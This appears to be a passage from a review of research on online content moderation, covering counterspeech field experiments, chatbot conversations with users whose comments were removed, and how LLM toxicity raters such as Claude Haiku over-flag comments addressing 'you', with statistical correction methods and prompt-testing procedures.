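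Bilewicz and colleagues call their norm messages "prescriptive" in a third sense, that of psychology, where a prescriptive norm is a belief about how people ought to behave. The prescriptive moderator in COSMOS is much harsher than these gentle appeals or the reminder about friends and family, so neither experiment can confirm or refute the simulated result for that framing.

### A larger follow-up on Twitter

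Several members of the Hangartner team ran a second experiment a year later, with 2,102 users. The experiment, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen et al., 2025), tested three kinds of empathetic message. One asked the tweet's author to imagine reading it as a member of the targeted group, one asked them to recall being attacked on Twitter, and one described how such tweets hurt a friend or colleague. A fourth message expressed disapproval: "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this."

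| Outcome | No reply | Disapproval | Three perspective messages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Likes for the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

After correction, only the rise in deletions following perspective messages is significant (p = 0.012). The fall in likes is significant before correction (p = 0.040) but not after it (p = 0.080). Deleted tweets count as having no likes. But the extra deletions affect fewer than 4% of tweets, so they could halve the number of likes only if people mostly deleted their popular tweets.

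The study found little evidence that empathy works better than disapproval. The share of later tweets that were xenophobic was the same after both kinds of message, and none of the three perspective messages differed significantly from disapproval in its effect on deletions or likes. The message about a hurt friend, which most resembles the 2021 empathy message, raised deletions by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 in the first experiment.

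Only 13 of the 418 replies to the counterspeech were apologetic, while 180 repeated the hostile point or attacked the sender and 225 were neutral. The researchers found no sign that one kind of message provoked more attacks than another.

### Conversations with a chatbot

*Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho et al., 2023), an early test of prompted moderators with people, found that the models could give specific and fair feedback but struggled to make people more respectful or cooperative. Foote, Kumar and colleagues later tried longer conversations with people whose comments moderators had removed, in *Taming toxic talk* (2026).

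They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and preregistered the experiment. When a community removed a comment that Perspective also scored as highly toxic, its author received an invitation to talk with a chatbot. Of 7,393 people, 893 agreed. The researchers then assigned them at random to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and used five approaches in two waves:

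| Wave | Approach | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain why the comment was inappropriate | 106 |
| 1 | Explain it with stories | 98 |
| 1 | Explain it with the community's norms and rules | 101 |
| 1 | Control | 91 |
| 2 | Ask what makes online conversations productive | 135 |
| 2 | Ask about past behaviour the person isn't proud of | 113 |
| 2 | Control | 249 |

Every chatbot's prompt included "Be kind and empathetic", so the experiment has no authoritative version. It compares kinds of kind conversation with no conversation.

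Many people in the first wave found the chatbot condescending. For the second wave, the researchers told it to be casual, avoid judging and talk about online behaviour in general. Hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and conversations in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. However, the researchers also made the invitation vaguer. About 20% of people accepted the first invitation, which mentioned their removed comment, but only 9% accepted the second. The second wave may have gone better partly because angrier people ignored the invitation.

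None of the approaches significantly changed people's behaviour over the following month. The table combines the approaches in each wave and shows the difference from the control group, with 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity, in standard deviations | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of toxic comments, in standard deviations | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
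| Chance of another removal, in percentage points | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |

#### Statistical power

These intervals rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Pooling the two waves gives an average effect on toxicity of almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations. That interval includes the 0.10 reduction in xenophobic tweets that Hangartner and colleagues reported, although the two studies measured different things. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.20 standard deviations, but would usually miss an effect half that size.

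The experiment is much less able to detect differences between chatbots. With about 100 people in each group, a difference between two chatbots would have to reach 0.40 standard deviations for the experiment to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether stories, rules or plain explanations work best.

Some of the 553 people assigned to a chatbot also had no real conversation with it. The later analyses cover only 456 of them, apparently because the rest never answered the chatbot's first question. Including all 553 keeps the comparison fair but makes any effect on those who did talk look smaller.

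#### Selection

Only 12% of the people invited took part, which limits the result to people willing to discuss their behaviour with a bot. How the other 88% would have reacted to a compulsory conversation is unknown. The low participation doesn't bias the comparison with the control group, because people were randomly assigned after they agreed to take part. The control group had also just had a comment removed, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a conversation to a removal.

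Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations were already unlikely to offend, which left little room for improvement. They cite their finding that people with a more toxic history had more hostile conversations. They put the difference between people one standard deviation above and below average toxicity at 80 percentage points. They appear to have misread a rescaled coefficient, since their other figures imply about 7 or 8 points and the whole model explains under 5% of the variation in hostility. Past toxicity also did not significantly predict who would reflect. The evidence for their explanation is therefore weak, though it may still be right.

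People may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or meant what they said but slipped back into old habits. In either case, a thoughtful conversation is weak evidence that someone will behave differently later.

### Tone in millions of removal messages

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million messages explaining removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025 for *Who, Why, and How*. They counted words in each message by category, combined the counts into broader features of language, and related these to what the user did next. They use "resistance" to mean that moderators kept removing an unusually large share of the user's later posts.

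| Feature of the message | Association with resistance |
|---|---|
| Descriptive positive framing | −0.443 |
| Warm social tone | −0.190 |
| Length and elaboration | +0.271 |
| Conversational register | +0.313 |
| Numbers about the community | +0.443 |

According to the paper's summary, warm, positive language tends to be associated with less resistance, and formal, authoritative or elaborate language with more. The table only partly supports this. A conversational register, the opposite of a formal one, is associated with more resistance, as is direct positive address, which combines a positive tone with words such as "you" and "we".

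The features don't separate warmth from authority either. "Warm social tone" combines social and emotional words with a score for confident, high-status language, and "numerical authority" combines the same score with numbers and pronouns. Neither feature identifies messages that threaten a ban.

Most of the removals were unrelated to rudeness. About half happened because of the user's account, which was usually too new, unverified or low in karma, Reddit's measure of a user's standing. About 1% were for harmful or illegal content, and even that category includes copyright infringement. A newcomer can count as resistant without being hostile, simply by posting again too early and having the second post removed.

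#### Why tone may not be the cause

Moderators choose their tone, and the choice can depend on the community, the offence and the user. In an invented example, a photography forum mostly sends warm messages and a political forum mostly sends formal ones. Tone makes no difference in either forum:

| Forum | Warm messages | Removed again | Formal messages | Removed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photography | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
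| Politics | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 1,000 | 185 (18.5%) |

The last row is misleading on its own because it makes formal language appear to nearly triple the rate of repeat offences. A larger sample would only make this false estimate more precise. Comparing messages within each forum corrects the error here, but real moderators may also write more sternly to users who have already caused trouble. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. Strict moderators may also both write formal messages and remove more posts, which would raise measured resistance even if users behaved identically.

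Random assignment removes these links because the user's past and the moderator's mood then can't affect the tone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions. Plain opinions without insults preceded the least hate and toxicity, and sarcasm sometimes helped too. The researchers matched similar cases to make the comparison fairer, but the same caution applies, because people may still offer plain opinions mainly in discussions that are likely to stay calm.

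### Tailored replies and generic warnings

An LLM can tailor its reply to each post, but the evidence conflicts on whether tailored messages work better than standard ones. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which LLM-written replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings about consequences reduced later hateful posting.

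The results of Cima and colleagues' own study partly conflict with this. They had Llama 2 13B answer 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit, using 36 combinations of training data and context. The context included earlier comments in the thread, the user's past posts and a summary of the user's style and interests. Crowd workers then rated typical replies from seven of the combinations. Simple prompts that combined the thread with the user's history improved the ratings for persuasiveness, but several other ways of adding context made the replies seem worse.

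The two studies measured different outcomes. Bär and colleagues observed what people posted, while the crowd workers guessed whether a reply would persuade somebody else to be civil, and nobody who had written a toxic comment received one. Such measures can disagree. In Foote and colleagues' second wave, a third of the conversations looked promising, but behaviour didn't measurably change. Cima and colleagues had already found in *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2025), an earlier version of the crowd-worker study, that human ratings correlated poorly with automatic measures of quality. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023) reports success in a live Twitter test about Ukrainian refugees, but it measured how much people engaged with harmful tweets, which can fall even if the people posting them don't change.

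The audience also differed. A crowd worker reads the exchange calmly, as an outsider. A reply that draws on ten of the user's old posts may seem thoughtful to an outsider but intrusive to the user. This is a guess, but showing the same replies to outsiders and to the people they address would be a simple, direct test.

Finally, "contextual" meant different things in the two studies. Bär and colleagues' model worked from the hateful post, while the better prompts in the later study also supplied the thread and the user's history. Because of this difference, and because both studies found that tailoring can do harm, the results may conflict less than they seem to. The successful message in the field experiment was both generic and a warning, so its success doesn't show that generic messages work better in general.

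That success seems to contradict Hangartner and colleagues, who found no consistent effect of warnings. But with 269 users in the warning group, their experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Warnings may work about as well as empathy, and each study happened to detect the benefit of a different one.

### What a stern moderator would add

None of the experiments with full details available tested real authority. The firmest message in each was fairly mild:

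| Experiment | Apparent sender | Firmest message |
|---|---|---|
| Bilewicz and colleagues | Reddit user | A request not to offend anybody |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Twitter user | A reminder that friends and family can see the tweet |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Twitter user | "You shouldn't use language like this" |
| Foote and colleagues | Researchers' chatbot | A kind explanation of the broken rules |

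A moderator can delete posts and ban people, so a warning from a moderator carries more weight than the same warning from a stranger. This could make it more effective, or make people angrier. Gennaro and colleagues cite *Short of Suspension* (2023), which found that warnings about suspension can reduce hate speech on Twitter. Threats of a penalty may well have some effect, but this finding doesn't show that they work better than kindness from the same moderator.

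A site could test how its users respond to kind and stern messages by assigning them at random and keeping the rule, length and penalty the same. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 1,570 users for each type of message. Foote and colleagues invited more people than that in eight months, but a test that relied on volunteers would need about 26,000 invitations at the acceptance rate in their study.

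## Choosing, checking and correcting an LLM rater

Messages to users are based on ratings, so when a rating is wrong, the site lectures someone who did nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22.3% of the 1.25 million news comments that Yue and Vance gave it, while the crowd called 7.6% toxic. In every 1,000 comments, it would catch about 49 of the 76 toxic ones and also flag 174 harmless ones.

If a person spent 30 seconds checking each flag, a site with 100,000 comments a day would need about 186 hours of checking a day. If Haiku flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, checking would take about 63 hours, but Haiku would miss many more toxic comments.

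Researchers usually care more about patterns, such as whether discussions become more toxic as they go on, than about single comments. Rating mistakes make a pattern look weaker if they are equally common everywhere, but can create a false pattern if they are more common in some parts of a discussion than in others.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance found that Haiku often misclassifies direct address as hostility. The table covers only comments that the crowd labeled non-toxic. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on older Jigsaw data.

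| Rater | Flagged, no "you" | Flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

To test whether the word "you" was itself responsible, they changed it to "they" and had Haiku label both versions. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". For non-toxic comments with two second-person words, as in the cycle-lane remark, the change lowered the flag rate by 8.7 percentage points. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies deep in a thread raised the flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

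Some of these edits also change how rude a comment is. "You're lecturing a fence post" is arguably ruder than "They're lecturing a fence post", because it mocks the person it addresses. Nobody re-rated the edited comments, so part of the drop may be justified. But the pattern was just as strong for comments that no crowd rater had found toxic or insulting. Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those that used it four or more times.

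Earlier models also flagged harmless remarks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* that about half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained no offensive terms, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo called "Yes you are." toxic. They look for the cause in topics that models associate with toxicity, such as politics and conspiracy theories, but several of their examples would also fit the "you" explanation.

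### A false rise in toxicity

People use "you" more often when they answer each other. The word or a form of it appears in 23% of non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku's false alarms therefore become more common further down a thread. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

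Yue and Vance show exactly how errors produce such a result. If L is the change in toxicity per level, then

L(model) = (TPR − FPR) × L(crowd) + S₁ + S₂

where S₁ measures how far false alarms become more common with depth and S₂ does the same for correct flags. For Haiku, the first term is 0.463 × (−0.12), or about −0.06. S₁ is 0.94 and S₂ is 0.04, which together give the reported rise of 0.93, allowing for rounding. Almost all of it comes from false alarms.

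Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample of 60,668 comments removed two thirds of the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered widened the gap.

A study could easily reach the wrong conclusion from these labels. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku's labels gave a different result from the crowd's on whether toxicity rose, fell or did neither in 70% to 100% of cases. Haiku's labels also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites in which the crowd's labels clearly ranked one site above the other.

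### Matching the flag rate and checking kappa

Haiku flags too many comments, and raising its threshold narrows the gap in the trend but does not close it. When Yue and Vance used the 0–100 scores to flag only as many comments as the crowd had, the gap fell from 1.19 to 0.39 points per level. Some of it remained because a higher threshold does not change the order of the comments, and those with "you" still rank too high. The gap was present at every flag rate they tested from 2% to 30%.

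At the crowd's flag rate, all seven LLMs in the study were between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. The effect of this weakness on the trend varied by model, and was too small to detect for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

A high kappa doesn't rule out a false trend either, because kappa depends only on how many errors a rater makes, not on where they fall. Yue and Vance prove that a rater with a kappa of 0.9 and the crowd's flag rate could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. These limits assume the worst arrangement of errors. In practice, a higher kappa usually meant a smaller distortion, and no rater with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend.

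On news comments, however, the LLMs' kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, far short of 0.6 and below the 0.43 of a single crowd rater. At the crowd's flag rate, the two Claude models had the highest kappas of the seven LLMs but also the largest false rises.

Correcting for the overall error rates makes the trend less accurate. The textbook method divides the trend by TPR − FPR, which would be right if both rates were the same at every depth. For Haiku, this more than doubles the false rise, from 0.93 to 2.02.

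### What changing the prompt did

Yue and Vance tried several other prompts, so their study is one of the few sources on how instructions affect a current model's toxicity ratings. The last column is Haiku's trend minus the crowd's, in percentage points per level.

| Prompt | Flagged | Kappa | Excess rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First comparison** | | | |
| Original | 22.2% | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| Instructions without "you" | 22.6% | 0.24 | 1.31 |
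| Note that addressing someone is not in itself toxic | 20.4% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Eight labelled examples | 22.8% | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| Sixteen labelled examples | 26.3% | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Extended reasoning | 24.0% | 0.23 | 2.07 |
| **Second comparison** | | | |
| Original | 22.5% | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| Yes/no question | 20.6% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Reversed answer scale | 20.1% | 0.28 | 1.07 |

Adding a sentence to fix a bias can make the bias worse. With the note about direct address, Haiku flagged fewer comments, but the excess rise grew, so the extra leniency must have gone mainly to comments near the top of a thread. Kappa stayed the same, so a site that checked only the flag rate and kappa would probably have kept the note.

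The flag rate was 2.4 points lower with the reversed scale. Repeating an identical prompt changed 2.4% of the labels, but those changes cancelled out and the flag rate stayed at 22.3%, so random variation between runs does not explain the drop. The order of the answers may not explain it either, because the reversed version also reworded the question and described the model as a research annotator instead of a moderator. The yes/no version used a different definition of toxicity.

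The 0–100 scores reduced the false rise more than any of these changes. Even when Yue and Vance set the cut-off to flag 20% of comments, the excess was only 0.51 points. The prompt for these scores, too, changed both the definition and the answer format. The study's paraphrases reworded the comments, not the instructions. Haiku flagged 26.7% of paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those that avoided it.

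Narrowing the question from toxicity to hate speech reduced the share of comments Haiku flagged from 47.6% to 14.8% in Reddit conversations collected for a study of hate speech. Among comments without hate speech, those containing the word "you" were 24 points more likely to be flagged than those without it when Haiku was asked about toxicity, but only 3 points more likely when it was asked about hate speech. Some of the extra toxicity flags were correct, since an insult can be toxic without being hate speech.

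### Correcting totals with human labels

A researcher can still use an unreliable rater by having people label a random sample and using their labels to correct the total. Suppose a model flags 22% of 100,000 comments. In a random sample of 1,000, the model flagged 230 comments as toxic and people labeled 80 as toxic. The model's rate in the sample is 15 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the comments is 22% − 15% = 7%.

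The human labels alone would give 8%. But the sample happened to contain slightly more flagged comments than the whole collection (23% instead of 22%), and the correction allows for this.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach and showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model. For a simple average, *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula as

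estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

The first sum adds the model's labels f(X) over the N comments in the large collection. The second sum adds the differences between the human label Y and the model's label over the n comments that people checked.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the estimate stays valid even if the model is poor, provided the model's predictions don't depend on the labelled sample. A researcher who picks the prompt whose ratings best match 1,000 human labels should therefore correct the estimate with a fresh labelled sample.

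Poor predictions can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which uses them fully. The table shows calculated 95% margins of error for the share of toxic comments, assuming 1,000 human labels, a much larger collection of comments and a true share of 7.6%. The better rater in the table is hypothetical.

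| Method | Haiku (TPR 65%, FPR 19%) | Better rater (TPR 90%, FPR 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.6 points | ±1.6 points |
| Original correction | ±2.6 points | ±1.0 points |
| Weighted correction | ±1.6 points | ±0.9 points |

With Haiku's error rates, the best weight is only about 0.19. At that weight, the model's labels for the entire collection would add about as much precision as 95 more human labels. An LLM that flags this freely helps little in estimating an overall share, even if it is cheap to run.

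#### Trends and unequal samples

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method for studies that measure how labels vary with another variable, such as reply depth. In one of its simulations, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence interval for the relationship contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), first trains a statistical model to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. It then replaces each label with

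Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

where g is the prediction, π is the chance that people would check this text, and R is 1 if they did and 0 if not. If people check 1 text in 100, each error they find counts 100 times, standing in for the errors in texts nobody checked.

The researcher has to know π, and it can't be zero for any text. Appealed comments can't replace a random sample, because nobody knows how likely each author was to appeal, and comments the site never flagged have no chance of being appealed.

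Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, differs mainly in which comments people label. It starts with a small pilot sample and then selects more comments in four waves. If a comment has weight w in the trend and the current model gives it a probability p of being toxic, its chance of selection is roughly proportional to |w|√(p(1 − p)). A comment with p = 0.5 is about 3.6 times as likely to be selected as one of equal weight with p = 0.02. Comments at unusual depths have more weight, so they are also more likely to be selected. The final estimate corrects for the unequal chances.

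| Method | Which comments people label | What the correction starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | A uniform random sample | The model's labels |
| *PPI++* | A uniform random sample | The model's labels, with an adjustable weight |
| DSL | Any sample with known chances of selection | A prediction learned from human labels |
| Threadsafe | Mostly comments that are influential and hard to predict | A prediction updated after each wave |

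In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, Threadsafe's intervals for trends were typically 0.75 times as wide as DSL's. With 1,000 labels, the typical margin of error was 0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. Even with 8,000 labels, the crowd's slight fall could not be distinguished from no trend. Yue and Vance chose some of the method's settings using the same collections they evaluated it on, so its advantage over DSL may be smaller on other collections.

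These methods correct totals and trends but not individual decisions, so a site can learn that only 7% of its comments are toxic and still hide the wrong ones.

### Testing a prompt before using it

A site can test its own prompt with the following procedure:

1. Write the standard once and keep it identical in every version of the prompt.
2. Take a random sample of comments and add extra borderline ones, where human raters disagreed or the model's score was near the cut-off. Have several people label each comment.
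3. Change the tone and the question separately, using the same comments and several wordings of each change. Include a reversed question to detect a lean towards "yes" or "no".
4. Rerun the original prompt alongside the new versions to measure the noise.
5. Compare each version's flip rate with that of the rerun, and calculate d′ and c to see whether discrimination or the threshold changed. Do this separately for borderline comments and for groups that the model might treat differently, such as comments in a particular dialect or comments with "you".
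6. Repeat the test on the same comments whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Suppose the test uses 4,000 comments. Rerunning the original prompt changes 96 labels (2.4%), and a sterner prompt changes 160 (4%), adding 110 flags and removing 50. The flip rates differ by 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so noise is an unlikely explanation, especially since most of the sterner prompt's changes added flags. In a group of 400 comments, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and the same difference could easily be due to chance, so a site that wants to compare groups needs a much larger sample.

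Comparing groups of comments reveals differences that an average over all comments would hide, such as the "you" effect. If non-toxic comments with and without "you" have the same spread of apparent toxicity, Haiku's flag rates imply a threshold 1.2 units lower for comments with four or more second-person words than for those with none. For a single crowd rater, the difference is about 0.3.

The procedure tests changes that shouldn't affect a rating. If the site changes the rule itself, it needs new human labels under the new rule, because a measure such as the override success rate counts unnecessary changes as successes. If the site only wants to flag more or fewer comments, it can move the cut-off on a score, as FlexGuard allows, without changing the wording.

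### One prompt or several

Averaging ratings over several prompts reduces the influence of any one wording. If different wordings cause independent errors, averaging over five prompts cuts the error variance to a fifth. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, recommend at least reporting results for a range of plausible prompts.

But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the prompts share. Averaging Haiku's flags over the six prompts in Yue and Vance's first comparison would give an excess rise of 1.54 points, the mean of the six figures, which is worse than the 1.24 points for the original prompt alone. Averaging also costs six times as much as using one prompt, and a user whose comment the site hides would have to challenge a decision based on six prompts instead of one.

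For everyday moderation, a site should probably use one prompt that has passed the test and keep a few alternatives for comments near the cut-off. If the alternatives disagree, a person can decide. In a study, costs and appeals matter less, so a researcher can report the result under each prompt. A conclusion that holds under only one wording is weak, although Haiku's false rise shows that prompts can agree on a wrong conclusion.

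### Rating and writing with separate prompts

A site could use a single prompt to rate a comment and write a message to its author. This would save a step, but the instructions for the message might affect the rating. No experiment appears to have compared a single prompt with separate prompts for toxicity. The closest evidence is that asking older models for an explanation changed their labels, sometimes by a lot.

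Separate prompts for the rating and the message avoid the problem. The first contains only the standard and the question, and produces a score. If the score is above the cut-off, the second prompt contains the comment, the rule it broke and instructions about tone. The site can then rewrite its messages without retesting its ratings. COSMOS used a similar split.

The extra cost is modest because only flagged comments need the second step. This adds 223 requests per 1,000 comments at Haiku's flag rate, or 76 at the crowd's. The total cost may even fall. Suppose the rating instructions take 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), the tone instructions 200 and each comment 60. A combined prompt then needs 560,000 input tokens per 1,000 comments, while separate prompts need about 451,000 at Haiku's flag rate, even if the second one repeats 150 tokens of rules.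 Generating the messages costs about the same either way.

The main drawback is that the second model may give a different reason from the one behind the rating. The site should therefore have the rating model output which rule the comment broke, and test whether this changes the ratings.

### When the prompt carries the rule

In older automated moderation, people labeled thousands of examples according to a site's policy, and a classifier learned from those labels. With policy as prompt, an LLM works directly from the written rules. A site can then change a rule by editing a sentence, but an edit meant only to improve the style can also change decisions.

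Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this with 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had sorted into categories such as hate, self-harm and not violating. They gave GPT-4o mini the same policy in different forms. The model was most accurate when the policy had bullet points and headings, and least accurate when it was wordier. Its accuracy was almost the same with altered punctuation (78.90%) as with a more concise version (78.97%), but it classified some requests differently under the two.

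With these accuracies, the two versions could disagree on anywhere from almost none of the requests to 42% of them. They would disagree on 42% if they never made a mistake on the same request.

Palla and colleagues also point out that it can be hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy's wording, the model's reading of it or both. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, along with records of inputs and outputs. This would show which rule and wording were in force when a decision was made, but not how the model reached it.

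#### Appeals and stated reasons

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that people should be able to contest moderation decisions, and that LLMs should only assist human moderators because a model can't be held accountable. For an appeal to work, the site has to keep the comment, the exact prompt, the model version and the model's answer. A person should then judge the comment against the published rule.

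Rerunning the same prompt is a poor way to handle appeals. If a model flags a borderline comment 70% of the time, three independent reruns have a 66% chance of producing at least one "not toxic" rating, so persistent users would win more often than others with equally good cases. If the model wrongly flags a comment every time, a rerun would repeat the error.

The reason given to the user should name the rule and quote the words that broke it, so that the user and the reviewer can check it. A model's own explanation is less reliable. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT models to explain false alarms, the answers were vague and formulaic. One explanation was that "Can you read?" was probably meant to belittle someone's understanding. But the researchers had asked why the comment was toxic, which left the model little room to answer that it wasn't. It would be fairer to ask whether the comment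 broke the rule before asking for a reason.

The published rule also has to match the one in the prompt. If the prompt contains an extra exception or an instruction to be strict, the site judges people by a rule they can't see. Some moderators prefer to keep their prompts secret because users could use them to evade the rules. A reasonable compromise is to publish the full standard, including exceptions, and keep private only the parts that don't change what counts as a violation, such as the output format.
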